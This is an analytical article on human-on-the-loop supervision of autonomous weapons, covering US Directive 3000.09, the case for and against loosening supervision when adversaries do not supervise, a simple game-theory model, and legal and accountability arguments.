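# Human supervision of autonomous weapons when adversaries do not supervise theirs

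## What human-on-the-loop supervision is and which rules require it

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an autonomous weapon can strike by itself while a person watches it and can stop it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The "loop" is the cycle of decisions from noticing a possible target to attacking it and checking the result, which soldiers also call the kill chain. Human-on-the-loop supervision gives people less control than having a human in the loop, where the weapon cannot strike until a person approves the target, but more than having a human out of the loop, where the weapon strikes by itself and nobody can intervene after activation.

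These phrases come from academic and policy debate. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. The two vocabularies match only roughly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop and contrasts them with supervised weapons. But the department's own definition counts supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, because even with an operator watching who can stop them, they can pick a target and fire if the operator does nothing.

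### One engagement, three arrangements

On a warship under attack from anti-ship missiles, for example, the radar detects an object low over the water. Software compares the object's speed, height and course with those of known threats and identifies it as a missile. The software then selects it as a target ahead of more distant ones and launches an interceptor. The radar checks whether the missile is still flying, and if it is, the system fires again.

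Software can detect, identify and assess targets in all three arrangements, which differ in the person's role between selection and strike. With a human in the loop, the console shows the missile and recommends a shot, but no interceptor leaves the ship until an operator approves it. In automatic mode, with a human on the loop, the crew has decided beforehand that the system may fire at anything in a given sector that fits the profile of an incoming missile. The operator watches the same display and can order the system to hold fire, but if the operator hesitates, looks away or is unsure, the interceptor launches. With the human out of the loop, the operator has no means of stopping the system, so the last human decision is to switch it on.

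Moving from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision reverses the default, so that an operator's doubt or delay permits a strike instead of preventing it. The time a supervisor has to stop the strike depends on the weapon and the threat, and may be very short.

A loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and dives on a target, goes through the same steps. It flies to a search area, its camera or other sensor detects a vehicle, its software identifies the vehicle as, for example, an air-defence launcher and selects it, and the drone dives. Someone else usually assesses the result, since the drone has destroyed itself. With a human in the loop, an operator looks at the video and approves the dive. With a human on the loop, the drone begins its attack without waiting for approval, but the operator can call it off. With nobody on the loop, no one can call the drone back.

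A drone's hardware does little to determine whether its operator is in the loop or on the loop. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator has to make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. Earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 had terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon to its target in the last part of its flight. The drone could keep following a target the operator had selected even if the data link dropped, but operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. The Israeli Harpy was more autonomous. By the early 1990s it could find and destroy radar transmitters, and it arguably already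 met the Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon.

The ship's supervisor sits a few metres from the system, but the drone's supervisor depends on a radio link, which is one of the first things a competent enemy will try to jam. The drone's designers have to choose whether it breaks off when the link fails or continues with the human out of the loop.

### Directive 3000.09

Most arguments about supervision centre on one rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), replaced a 2012 text of the same name. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The directive is department policy, not a statute. It covers armed systems, including guided munitions, but not mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or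 munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Its definitions classify a weapon by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department lets the weapon's software find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in at the end, provided that the operator chooses the target. A specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. A loitering munition is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against the tank platoon a scout drone has just filmed, but autonomous when the operator sends it to find any tank of that model in a valley.

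The boundary is less clear in practice. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not settle whether the commander's original choice still covers each tank or whether the drones are now selecting targets themselves.

The directive's glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a drone that an enemy can cut off from its supervisor hardly qualifies as operator-supervised unless its designers have provided for that case. This reading matters much more for loitering munitions than for ships.

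All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that both the commander and the operator can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. The weapons must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an engagement within the time and geographic area the commander intended, or else end it or return to an operator for further input. The department accepts some risk of unintended engagements, since its definition of failure refers to reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission.

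Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, for which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the development stage, the officials verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the fielding stage, they look for test results, trained operators, an interface operators can readily understand, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does not behave as intended. Weapons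 with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also need the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it "in cases of urgent military need".

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they are not intended to work in an autonomous mode. So are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, to equipment. The exemptions that matter most here are for supervised defence. An operator-supervised weapon needs no senior review if it selects and engages materiel (equipment, not people) to protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The same applies if it does so to protect deployed remote-controlled or autonomous vehicles and vessels. These exemptions cover the ship in automatic mode but not the loitering munition hunting for launchers, even if the munition has a supervisor.

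*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the Department of Defense's earlier text, had narrower exemptions, and some other provisions have since changed.

| Provision | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | Crewed bases, and crewed platforms with the weapon on board; no selecting humans as targets | Also defence by networked weapons located elsewhere, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels; materiel targets only |
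| Loss of the radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not go on to select new targets by itself | No equivalent rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other operational constraints |
| Risk to non-targets | Not a separate item in the review | Reviewers must verify that design and planned use account for it |
| Emergency waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause, though a separate clause still obliges the services to do legal reviews |

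Early readings of these changes conflicted. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account, said the core of the policy was unchanged. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023), written for the Arms Control Association, said the new version seemed intended to ease such weapons into the arsenal. The texts give some support to both readings. The new version kept the general standard and the two-stage approval, and gave reviewers new things to check. But it also exempted more supervised weapons from senior review and dropped the lost-link rule. Dropping that rule probably matters less than it first appears, because a drone that picks its own targets after losing contact is by definition an autonomous weapon. A weapon meant to work that way has to go through the review, so senior officials now decide whether to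 allow a design that used to be prohibited for one class of weapon.

### What the directive does not require

The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. A weapon that selects and attacks people with no supervisor is subject to the senior review, but the directive does not forbid the reviewers to approve it.

The directive also does not require a human in the loop, and the word "loop" does not appear in the 2023 text. Officials often give a different impression. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The statement could be defended if "in the loop" means that a person decided at some point to use the weapon.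 By that definition, a crew that launched a Harpy was also in the loop, so the phrase does not indicate whether a person approved the target.

Strictly speaking, the directive requires a human on the loop only for a weapon that is to use one of the exemptions for supervised defence. Two other provisions come close to a general duty. Interfaces must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions, and the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. Neither provision requires anyone to watch a particular attack or guarantees that an operator can communicate with the weapon after launch. An offensive weapon needs the same paperwork with or without a supervisor, although having one presumably helps persuade reviewers that human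 judgment plays an appropriate role.

American practice may well be more cautious than the directive requires. Just Security says the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and it found no reports otherwise. Outsiders have little evidence to check this against. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, either because no proposed weapon had combined the features that trigger it or because officials had waived it. By 2023 the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required the department by law to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive and of any waiver, and to report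 every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

### Human judgment and meaningful human control

The American standard is deliberately loose. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term and argues that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human judgment here means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not controlling it manually, and people may make all of these decisions before launch.

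Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control. It has no agreed definition either, and according to Just Security it is as ambiguous as the American standard. The two differ partly in emphasis, since "control" suggests a hold over the weapon that lasts while it operates, whereas "judgment" describes a decision that a person can make and then be finished with.

Suppose a commander sends a radar-hunting drone over a stretch of desert for two hours. No one can recall it, but the commander knows that every radar there belongs to the enemy and that the drone will crash harmlessly if it finds nothing. Under the American standard, the commander may well have exercised an appropriate level of judgment. People who think meaningful control includes the power to halt each attack would have to reject the mission, while those who think tight limits on target, place and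 time amount to control could accept it. Much of the disagreement about supervision is over this question, and adopting the phrase "meaningful control" does not settle it.

Governments also mix the two standards. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a 2024 British defence ministry publication uses "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's broader policy refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". "Control" is the stricter term, but "context-appropriate" is nearly as flexible as the American qualifier. NATO's principles for military AI are closer to the American wording, with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

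### From defence to attack

In 2012 the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to fire by themselves in defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It gave no long justification for this exemption, but the wording indicates most of the reasoning. In a time-critical attack, a missile may arrive before an operator can approve a shot. In a saturation attack, there are too many missiles for operators to approve each shot individually. In both cases, requiring a human in the loop could mean losing a ship and the people aboard.

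Other features of the setting made the risk easier to accept. The weapon defends a known place and fires at things coming towards it. Its targets are objects, and fast missiles look little like anything civilians operate, although friendly or civilian aircraft can stray into the sector. The supervisor is on site and usually has a good awareness of the surroundings and a strong personal interest in the system working properly. The crew can switch off automatic mode when the attack is over.

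The 2023 exemptions already stretch this reasoning, because an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to save and a networked weapon may fire from some distance away from what it protects. In both cases, though, the supervised weapon is still responding to an attack.

Most of those features are absent in attack. A loitering munition searches for targets in places where its operators may not fully know who else is present. It has to tell a military truck from a civilian one, or a fighter from a farmer, which is much harder than recognising a missile in flight. Holding fire also risks less, since breaking off a drone attack usually means losing only a target and perhaps the drone, whereas a ship may be lost if its defences do not fire in time. The attacker tends to choose when to strike, so lack of time is a weaker argument for autonomy. Those who want autonomy in attack rely more on arguments about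 jamming, targets that move before an operator can respond, and the number of drones one person would have to watch.

The long acceptance of automatic missile defence is weak evidence that supervised attack is acceptable, because it rested on conditions that an attacking drone seldom meets. That does not prove supervised attack unacceptable. But while the supervisor of a ship's missile defence is mainly there to catch a malfunction or a stray aircraft, the supervisor of a drone over a village may be the last check on whether the target is lawful, and has to work through a link that the enemy is trying to cut.

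That link, and the seconds a supervisor needs, seem to be a disadvantage if the adversary accepts neither. Armed forces that supervise their autonomous weapons therefore face the question of whether to continue. One answer is to loosen supervision and let weapons strike with nobody able to stop them where waiting for a person would mean losing. Another is to keep a person on the loop regardless. Supporters of this view argue that an adversary's conduct doesn't change the law of armed conflict (the rules of war, which protect civilians) or the harm an unsupervised weapon can do. Many states and campaigners would rather bind all sides by agreement, so that no side is disadvantaged by being the only one to show restraint. The remaining answer is for people to limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long before they launch it, and to rely less on a supervisor who may have no time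 to act.

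## The case for loosening supervision when adversaries do not supervise

The argument for loosening supervision starts with the prediction that some adversaries will let machines decide when to strike. Machines that do not wait for a person can act faster and be used in larger numbers at once, so a force that waits will lose to one that does not. The last premise is that losing to such an adversary would be morally worse than the harm that unsupervised weapons might do. Hardly anyone has made the whole argument in one place. American officials and advisers made parts of it over roughly a decade, and several of them did not conclude that supervision should be loosened.

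### From the adversary's choice to defeat

Robert Work, US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, gave a political explanation for the prediction. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he hypothesised that authoritarian regimes, which see people as the weak link, will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He relied mainly on historical evidence, saying that Soviet planners had meant their reconnaissance-strike complex, a network joining sensors to precise long-range weapons, to be completely automated. He also quoted Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, who thought a fully robotic unit capable of independent operations might soon be possible. At a Washington Post event in March 2016, reported by the NZ Herald, Work added that such regimes may like independent weapons because these weapons keep the power to act among a handful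 of leaders.

This explanation is plausible but could also support the opposite conclusion. A ruler who distrusts his officers may prefer software to them, or may require them to ask permission before every strike.

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, expected adversaries to delegate firing decisions to machines because he thought they cared less about civilians. In August 2016, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), he described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed by itself, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. Kendall said it would take "nothing" to automate the shot. He expected others to do it and feared that the United States would be at a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. A Pentagon spokesman later said that Kendall had never suggested changing American policies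 or values.

Kendall's remarks combine two sources of speed. Software can react faster than a gunner, and an army that cares little about whom it kills can skip checking who is near the target. Removing the supervisor gives a state the faster reaction, but checking for civilians still causes delay unless software can do it or the state cares less about the answer. The United States could therefore copy some of the advantage Kendall feared only by also taking less care to spare civilians.

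Requiring an operator to approve each target also limits how many drones can attack at once. A supervisor who only has to object can cover more of them, although at some number he can no longer follow what they are doing. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, but *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially if armed forces use lethal drones in swarms.

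Proponents of loosening supervision have argued least for the claim that slower decisions lead to defeat. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that states which restrain themselves give up technology that could be decisive where speed and accuracy matter. In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), Work similarly claimed that the side with the best algorithms will have "a decisive advantage". But better algorithms can also help a force that keeps its supervisors, so the remark does little to show that supervision loses wars.

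In his 2015 speech, Work expected people working with machines to beat fully automated forces. He cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers defeated both grandmasters and machines. Kendall replied that Work might be right for now, but that he did not know for how long.

Journalists often attribute the fear of a disadvantage to Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but his own words give it less support. In The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Prepared for Lethal Robotic Weapons Systems Unconstrained by Ethics?*, the journalist, not Groen, says that American forces could be at a disadvantage because doctrine always requires a human in the loop, a requirement that Directive 3000.09 does not contain. Groen makes nearly the opposite point in the article, that "we actually gain tempo and speed and capability"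 by building in ethics from the start. At a joint briefing with Work in April 2021 (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), he spoke of warfare that moves at machine speed, but also of an ethical baseline that guides testing and is the basis for trusting the systems. He plainly thought the competition was serious, but these remarks do not show that he thought supervision put American forces at a disadvantage.

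David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, makes the fullest moral case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that the alternative to using autonomous weapons is defeat by nations with "radically different values and interests". He questions the morality of restricting these weapons to avoid possible civilian deaths when adversaries are certain to commit atrocities. He also thinks they can reduce civilian harm, because they aim precisely and do not get tired, frightened or vengeful.

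The comparison is persuasive if the choice really is between some extra mistakes by unsupervised weapons and conquest by a brutal enemy. It is much less persuasive if supervision makes little difference to who wins, because a state would then be accepting the extra mistakes for little or no gain. Deptula's essay is also mostly a defence of having autonomous weapons, and he says that designers can build appropriate human oversight into them, so a state could accept nearly everything he writes and still keep a person on the loop.

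### The 2021 commission

The US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), headed by Work and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (The Next Web, 2021), made the most official statement of this view in its final report of March 2021. The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* finds little evidence that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures for designing and using such weapons. Russia and China have published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09, and the commission describes their processes as secret "if they exist at all". This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, though states can also keep strict controls secret.

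The commission opposed a global ban for three reasons. States had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons after years of talks at the United Nations, so a treaty might be too vague or cover weapons that the United States already uses. Inspectors could not verify compliance without short-notice access to the code in other countries' weapons, which no state is likely to allow. Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mostly increase pressure on countries that obey the law. A ban might also split the United States from allies who joined. The commission left room for limits on particular types of weapon if states could one day verify them.

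The commission's advice on the human role was more moderate than its reputation. It endorsed the Pentagon's position that decisions to take life must involve human judgment. It said that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete the remaining steps by itself. Human authorisation would be more frequent in a changing city than under the sea or in space. The commission called explicit approval of every step "neither realistic nor desirable", partly because commanders might turn to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. This reasoning counts against always having a human in the loop, but it does not rule out having one on the loop.

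### Three versions of the conclusion

People who accept the argument can still disagree about when a state should act on it.

In the most cautious version of the case, a state keeps supervising its weapons until an enemy stops supervising its own. Gen. Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked who would want "to cross it first", referring to letting machines kill. A state that takes this position promises not to be first. Work's statements as deputy secretary are close to this position, although he never announced a condition for ending supervision. "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision," he said at the March 2016 event (Pellerin, 2016, *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*). He made an exception for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare, and in his speech the year before he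 had also wanted machines to protect people under attack at machine speed. He warned that other countries might go further, and said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the issue.

Under this position, a state must supervise its weapons in peacetime and at the start of a war, and accept any early losses that result. It must also decide what counts as the enemy going first. A single drone that flies on after its radio link fails is poor evidence of a policy of unsupervised use, and the wreckage may not show whether anyone could have stopped it. By the commission's own account, states have no feasible technical way to show each other whether a weapon is autonomous. The government would also have to say whether supervision lapses everywhere or only against that enemy and that kind of weapon, and whether it returns if the enemy restores its own. A force cannot safely switch to a mode that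 its engineers have never tested, so the promise is hard to act on without preparation.

A second version makes that preparation the policy. The state builds weapons that can work unsupervised, tests them, takes them through senior review and keeps the unsupervised mode switched off. Kendall's tank suggests that switching it on could be a small step. The state has to pay for the weapons, train crews to use the unsupervised mode, and decide who may turn it on and on what evidence. It also has to decide how much to disclose. Work's general rule for new weapons was to "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". That rule is hard to apply here, because the unsupervised mode can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and an enemy who does know has little reason to believe that it will stay off.

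The third version is to drop supervision at once. Strictly speaking, it does not depend on adversaries, because if removing the supervisor wins battles, it should also win them against an enemy that supervises its weapons. A state that takes this course accepts immediately that nobody will be able to stop some mistaken attacks, and it relies on testing and on decisions made before launch. Work, Kendall, Groen and the commission did not ask for this in the statements described here. Gen. David Thompson of the US Space Force came closer when he told cadets that the country will need machines that decide to kill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. However, the task he said "can't wait" was facing the ethical dilemmas.

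In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, written at the US Army War College, Pfaff (2020) writes that the Pentagon has "little choice" but to develop military AI, because adversaries without the same ethical concerns are doing so. He also grants that keeping a person in the decision often means giving up some of what the machine can do. But he would use weapons that an operator cannot stop only where commanders can trust them to perform at least as well as human soldiers. On this view, an adversary's conduct can be a reason to develop military AI but not to use it unsupervised, because that conduct does not make the weapon more reliable.

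### The choice as a one-round game

A simple game helps show what the argument assumes. Before a war, two rival states each decide whether to keep supervision or drop it, without seeing the other's decision. Each state values each outcome by everything it cares about, including military success, accidents, dead civilians and the risk of a wider war. The numbers below are invented, and the letters are standard in game theory.

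| Outcome for one state | First set of values | Second set of values |
|---|---|---|
| Only it drops supervision (T) | 5 | 3 |
| Both keep supervision (R) | 3 | 4 |
| Both drop supervision (P) | 1 | 2 |
| Only it keeps supervision (S) | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of values, a state whose rival keeps supervision gets 5 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops supervision, the state gets 1 by dropping and 0 by keeping. Dropping is therefore better whatever the rival intends. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps supervision, dropping gives 5*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and keeping gives 3*p*, a difference of 1 + *p*. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states drop supervision and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

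In the second set of values, a state now prefers joint supervision to being the only one without it. It might have this preference if its own unsupervised weapons would hit civilians or friendly troops, or start fights nobody ordered, often enough to outweigh the military advantage. Keeping supervision is worth 4*p* and dropping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so keeping it is better only if *p* is above 2/3. There are two stable outcomes, both states keeping supervision or both dropping it, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. This is usually called an assurance game or stag hunt.

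The threshold of 2/3 comes from the formula (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)], which holds when R is larger than T and P is larger than S. Here P − S is what a state loses by being the only one to supervise, and R − T is what it gains by keeping supervision when its rival does too. If being the only one to supervise is less disastrous, so that S is 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1/2. If S rises above P, keeping supervision is best even against a rival certain to drop it. Work's bet on people and machines working together is roughly a bet that S is above P. If he was right, his prediction about authoritarian regimes gives the United States no reason to imitate them.

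The dispute is therefore partly about which game the states are playing. Dropping supervision at once, whatever the rival does, makes sense with the first set of values, while waiting for the rival to go first makes sense with the second, if a state can detect the change in time to respond. A reserve raises S because a state that has guessed wrong can switch modes quickly instead of fighting the whole war at a disadvantage. This makes it safer for a state to keep supervision even when it is less optimistic about its rival.

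The two sides may also have different values. Suppose the United States has the second set and its rival the first. The rival will drop supervision whatever the United States does, so *p* is 0, and the United States gets 2 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping it. This is probably the fairest reading of what Kendall feared. Under it, Americans can sincerely prefer a world in which everyone supervises and still conclude that they must drop supervision. That conclusion depends on both the claim about the rival's preferences and the claim that P is larger than S, and Work accepted only the first.

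The commission used the phrase "classic prisoner's dilemma", but its reasoning about nuclear weapons fits an assurance game, in which trust is worth building even without proof. It recommended that the United States, Russia and China each declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify these declarations but said they might still help, because countries confident that their rivals were not automating nuclear launch would have less incentive to do it themselves. In a true prisoner's dilemma, that confidence would make no difference. For autonomous weapons in general, however, the commission treated the lack of verification as a reason to refuse a ban. One can defend the difference, since a state gains little from letting software start a nuclear war and may gain a good deal from faster drones, but that defence depends on an estimate of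 the payoffs.

A model with a single round and hidden choices fits software better than tanks. According to Breaking Defense (2017), Work said that analysts can learn something about a new Russian tank by watching it cross Red Square, but that they can find out only in battle what an adversary's AI can do. Still, the model leaves out that states choose weapon by weapon, not once for a whole arsenal. They can also respond over years to what they learn about each other, which gives them reasons for restraint that don't exist in a single round.

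### Whether the fear creates the threat

Critics say that acting on this argument can create the adversary it predicts. If American planners expect China to drop supervision, they build weapons that can operate without it. Chinese planners see the programme, or suspect a secret one, and become less confident of American restraint. In the assurance game, this can push both sides' confidence below the threshold for restraint and lead to an outcome neither wanted, even though each judged the other correctly in the end. A reserve can have the same effect, because it makes restraint safer for the state that holds it but gives the rival less reason to believe in that restraint.

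Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the commission's report "shocking and frightening" and warned that weapons that decide whom to kill would proliferate, according to BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* interpreted the commissioners as saying that the United States must race ahead because China and Russia could not be trusted to comply with a ban. The commission itself acknowledged part of the danger, writing that competition could press states to field untested systems and favour faster-reacting designs, which would leave less time for human oversight.

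Deptula concedes in his reply that autonomous weapons carry real risks of an arms race and instability in a crisis. He argues that development will go ahead whether or not the United States takes part, that treaties are unlikely to help, and that a credible deterrent restrains adversaries better than a ban would. If China or Russia gained a large lead, he says, it might think it could win with a quick attack, so American restraint could make war more likely.

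In the terms of the game, Deptula is saying that the adversary's choice does not depend on the American one. If that is true, the critics' objection fails, because a rival with the first set of values drops supervision whatever it expects the United States to do, and American fear does not cause that choice. If the rival's values are closer to the second set, the objection is serious. Deptula's reply is also a stronger argument for building autonomous weapons than for loosening supervision of them. A state that refuses to build autonomous weapons may well fall behind, but one that builds them and keeps people watching them has not opted out of anything, and its rivals have less to fear from it. Deterrence may discourage an enemy from attacking without giving it any reason to supervise the weapons it uses once a war has begun.

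Even Work thought some restraint still made sense between rivals. He favoured talks to rule out systems that could order a pre-emptive or retaliatory strike on their own, and thought avoiding them was in every competitor's interest.

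## The case for keeping supervision whatever adversaries do

Supporters of supervision deny that an adversary's use of unsupervised weapons is a reason to use them too. They argue that the law of armed conflict binds each side separately and that a person must answer for every killing, and neither argument has much to do with winning. They also make practical arguments about mistaken targets, the safety of a state's own troops and allies, and the danger that two automated forces start or widen a war by accident. A large enough military disadvantage could outweigh the practical arguments. The arguments from law and responsibility are harder to outweigh, but they support having a human on the loop less than they first appear to.

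### Law without reciprocity

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state suspend its duties under most treaties if another party seriously breaches the agreement. Its fifth paragraph excludes provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, especially bans on reprisals against them. If one army shoots its prisoners, the other must still keep its own prisoners alive, because they did not commit the breach.

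Customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as binding, extends the principle to countries that have not joined a particular treaty. Henckaerts (2005), *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, presents a large study of these rules by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Under Rule 140 of the study's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, the duty to respect the law of armed conflict does not depend on reciprocity.

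In its legal casebook, the ICRC concedes that reciprocity and the fear of reprisals may contribute to respect for the law. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law, and treaties now forbid most kinds. The few kinds still allowed would hardly help a state that wants to drop supervision, because a reprisal must respond to an unlawful act, and an enemy that uses unsupervised weapons may not have committed one.

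Non-reciprocity resolves part of Frank Kendall's worry about adversaries who care less about civilians. Even if a rival gains useful speed by ignoring who is near the target, the United States may not lawfully do the same.

But no general rule of this law requires a supervisor. Supervision is mostly a matter of national policy, like the Pentagon's directive. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. They did so under much the same law as today's. People who want supervision to be legally required are mostly asking for a new rule. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the organisation's law blog, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz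 (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law governs human decisions and does not cover killing without them.

Rule 19 in the ICRC's list is the existing duty closest to a requirement for supervision. An attacker must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A state that launches a weapon nobody can recall gives up the means to do this, and supporters of supervision can argue that giving it up is itself a failure to take a feasible precaution. Their argument is stronger for loitering munitions than for artillery shells, which also cannot be recalled and which the law has never forbidden. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, while a loitering munition may search for two hours, during which a school bus can drive into the area.

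The enemy's conduct can also affect what counts as "feasible". If the enemy jams every radio link, keeping a supervisor in contact may not be feasible. But the attacker still has a duty to judge whether the weapon can tell soldiers from civilians in that place without help. If it can't, the attack is unlawful whatever the enemy is doing.

The best reply for those who would loosen supervision is Deptula's claim that well-designed autonomous weapons can comply with the law. If he is right about a given weapon in a given setting, the law gives little reason to insist on a supervisor there, but an adversary's use of unsupervised weapons can't make a weapon lawful if it doesn't comply.

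### Who answers for the decision

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence department institute in Hawaii, Filler argues that responsibility follows authority and that commanders cannot delegate it. Just as the captain of a US Navy ship remains responsible for a negligent collision that happens while she is asleep in her cabin, he argues, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does. His main fear is that commanders will treat confidence scores and validation procedures as a "moral car wash" and experience a killing as technically authorised rather than as something they chose.

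On this view, a commander can't shift the blame to the software, or to the rival whose conduct made speed seem necessary. But the captain in Filler's example is asleep, away from the bridge. If she can still be responsible, a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody is watching. Filler accepts this. He says humans exercise control through testing, legal review, operating limits and the decision to activate the weapon, and he dismisses "the fantasy of stopping it mid-flight". A US Army War College (2026) monograph similarly advises the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activation, and to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement.

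Having a supervisor can even make it harder to hold the right person to account. Suppose an operator is watching twenty drones and has three seconds to object to each attack. If one hits an ambulance, the operator is the obvious person to blame, although the officers who set up the arrangement knew that nobody could do the job. Filler describes this pattern, in which operators are blamed although they had no practical way to intervene, while senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control.

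Filler also gives opponents of supervision the argument that a commander who refuses a precise, tightly constrained AI system and uses a less discriminating human process instead has accepted avoidable deaths to keep a clear conscience. For Filler, this choice may also be a case of "dirty hands", philosophers' term for the guilt leaders bear even when they choose the lesser evil.

But he sets strict conditions for using such weapons. A commander who cannot explain when, why and where a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. He thinks a simpler weapon may be ethically preferable to a more advanced one whose behaviour nobody can predict. A state that rushed unsupervised weapons into service because a rival had done so would probably fail this test. Others doubt that states will keep to such conditions under pressure. E-International Relations' *Effective,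 Deployable, Accountable* (2021) argues that the debate over regulation is pushing states to choose two of those three qualities, and that they are most likely to give up accountability.

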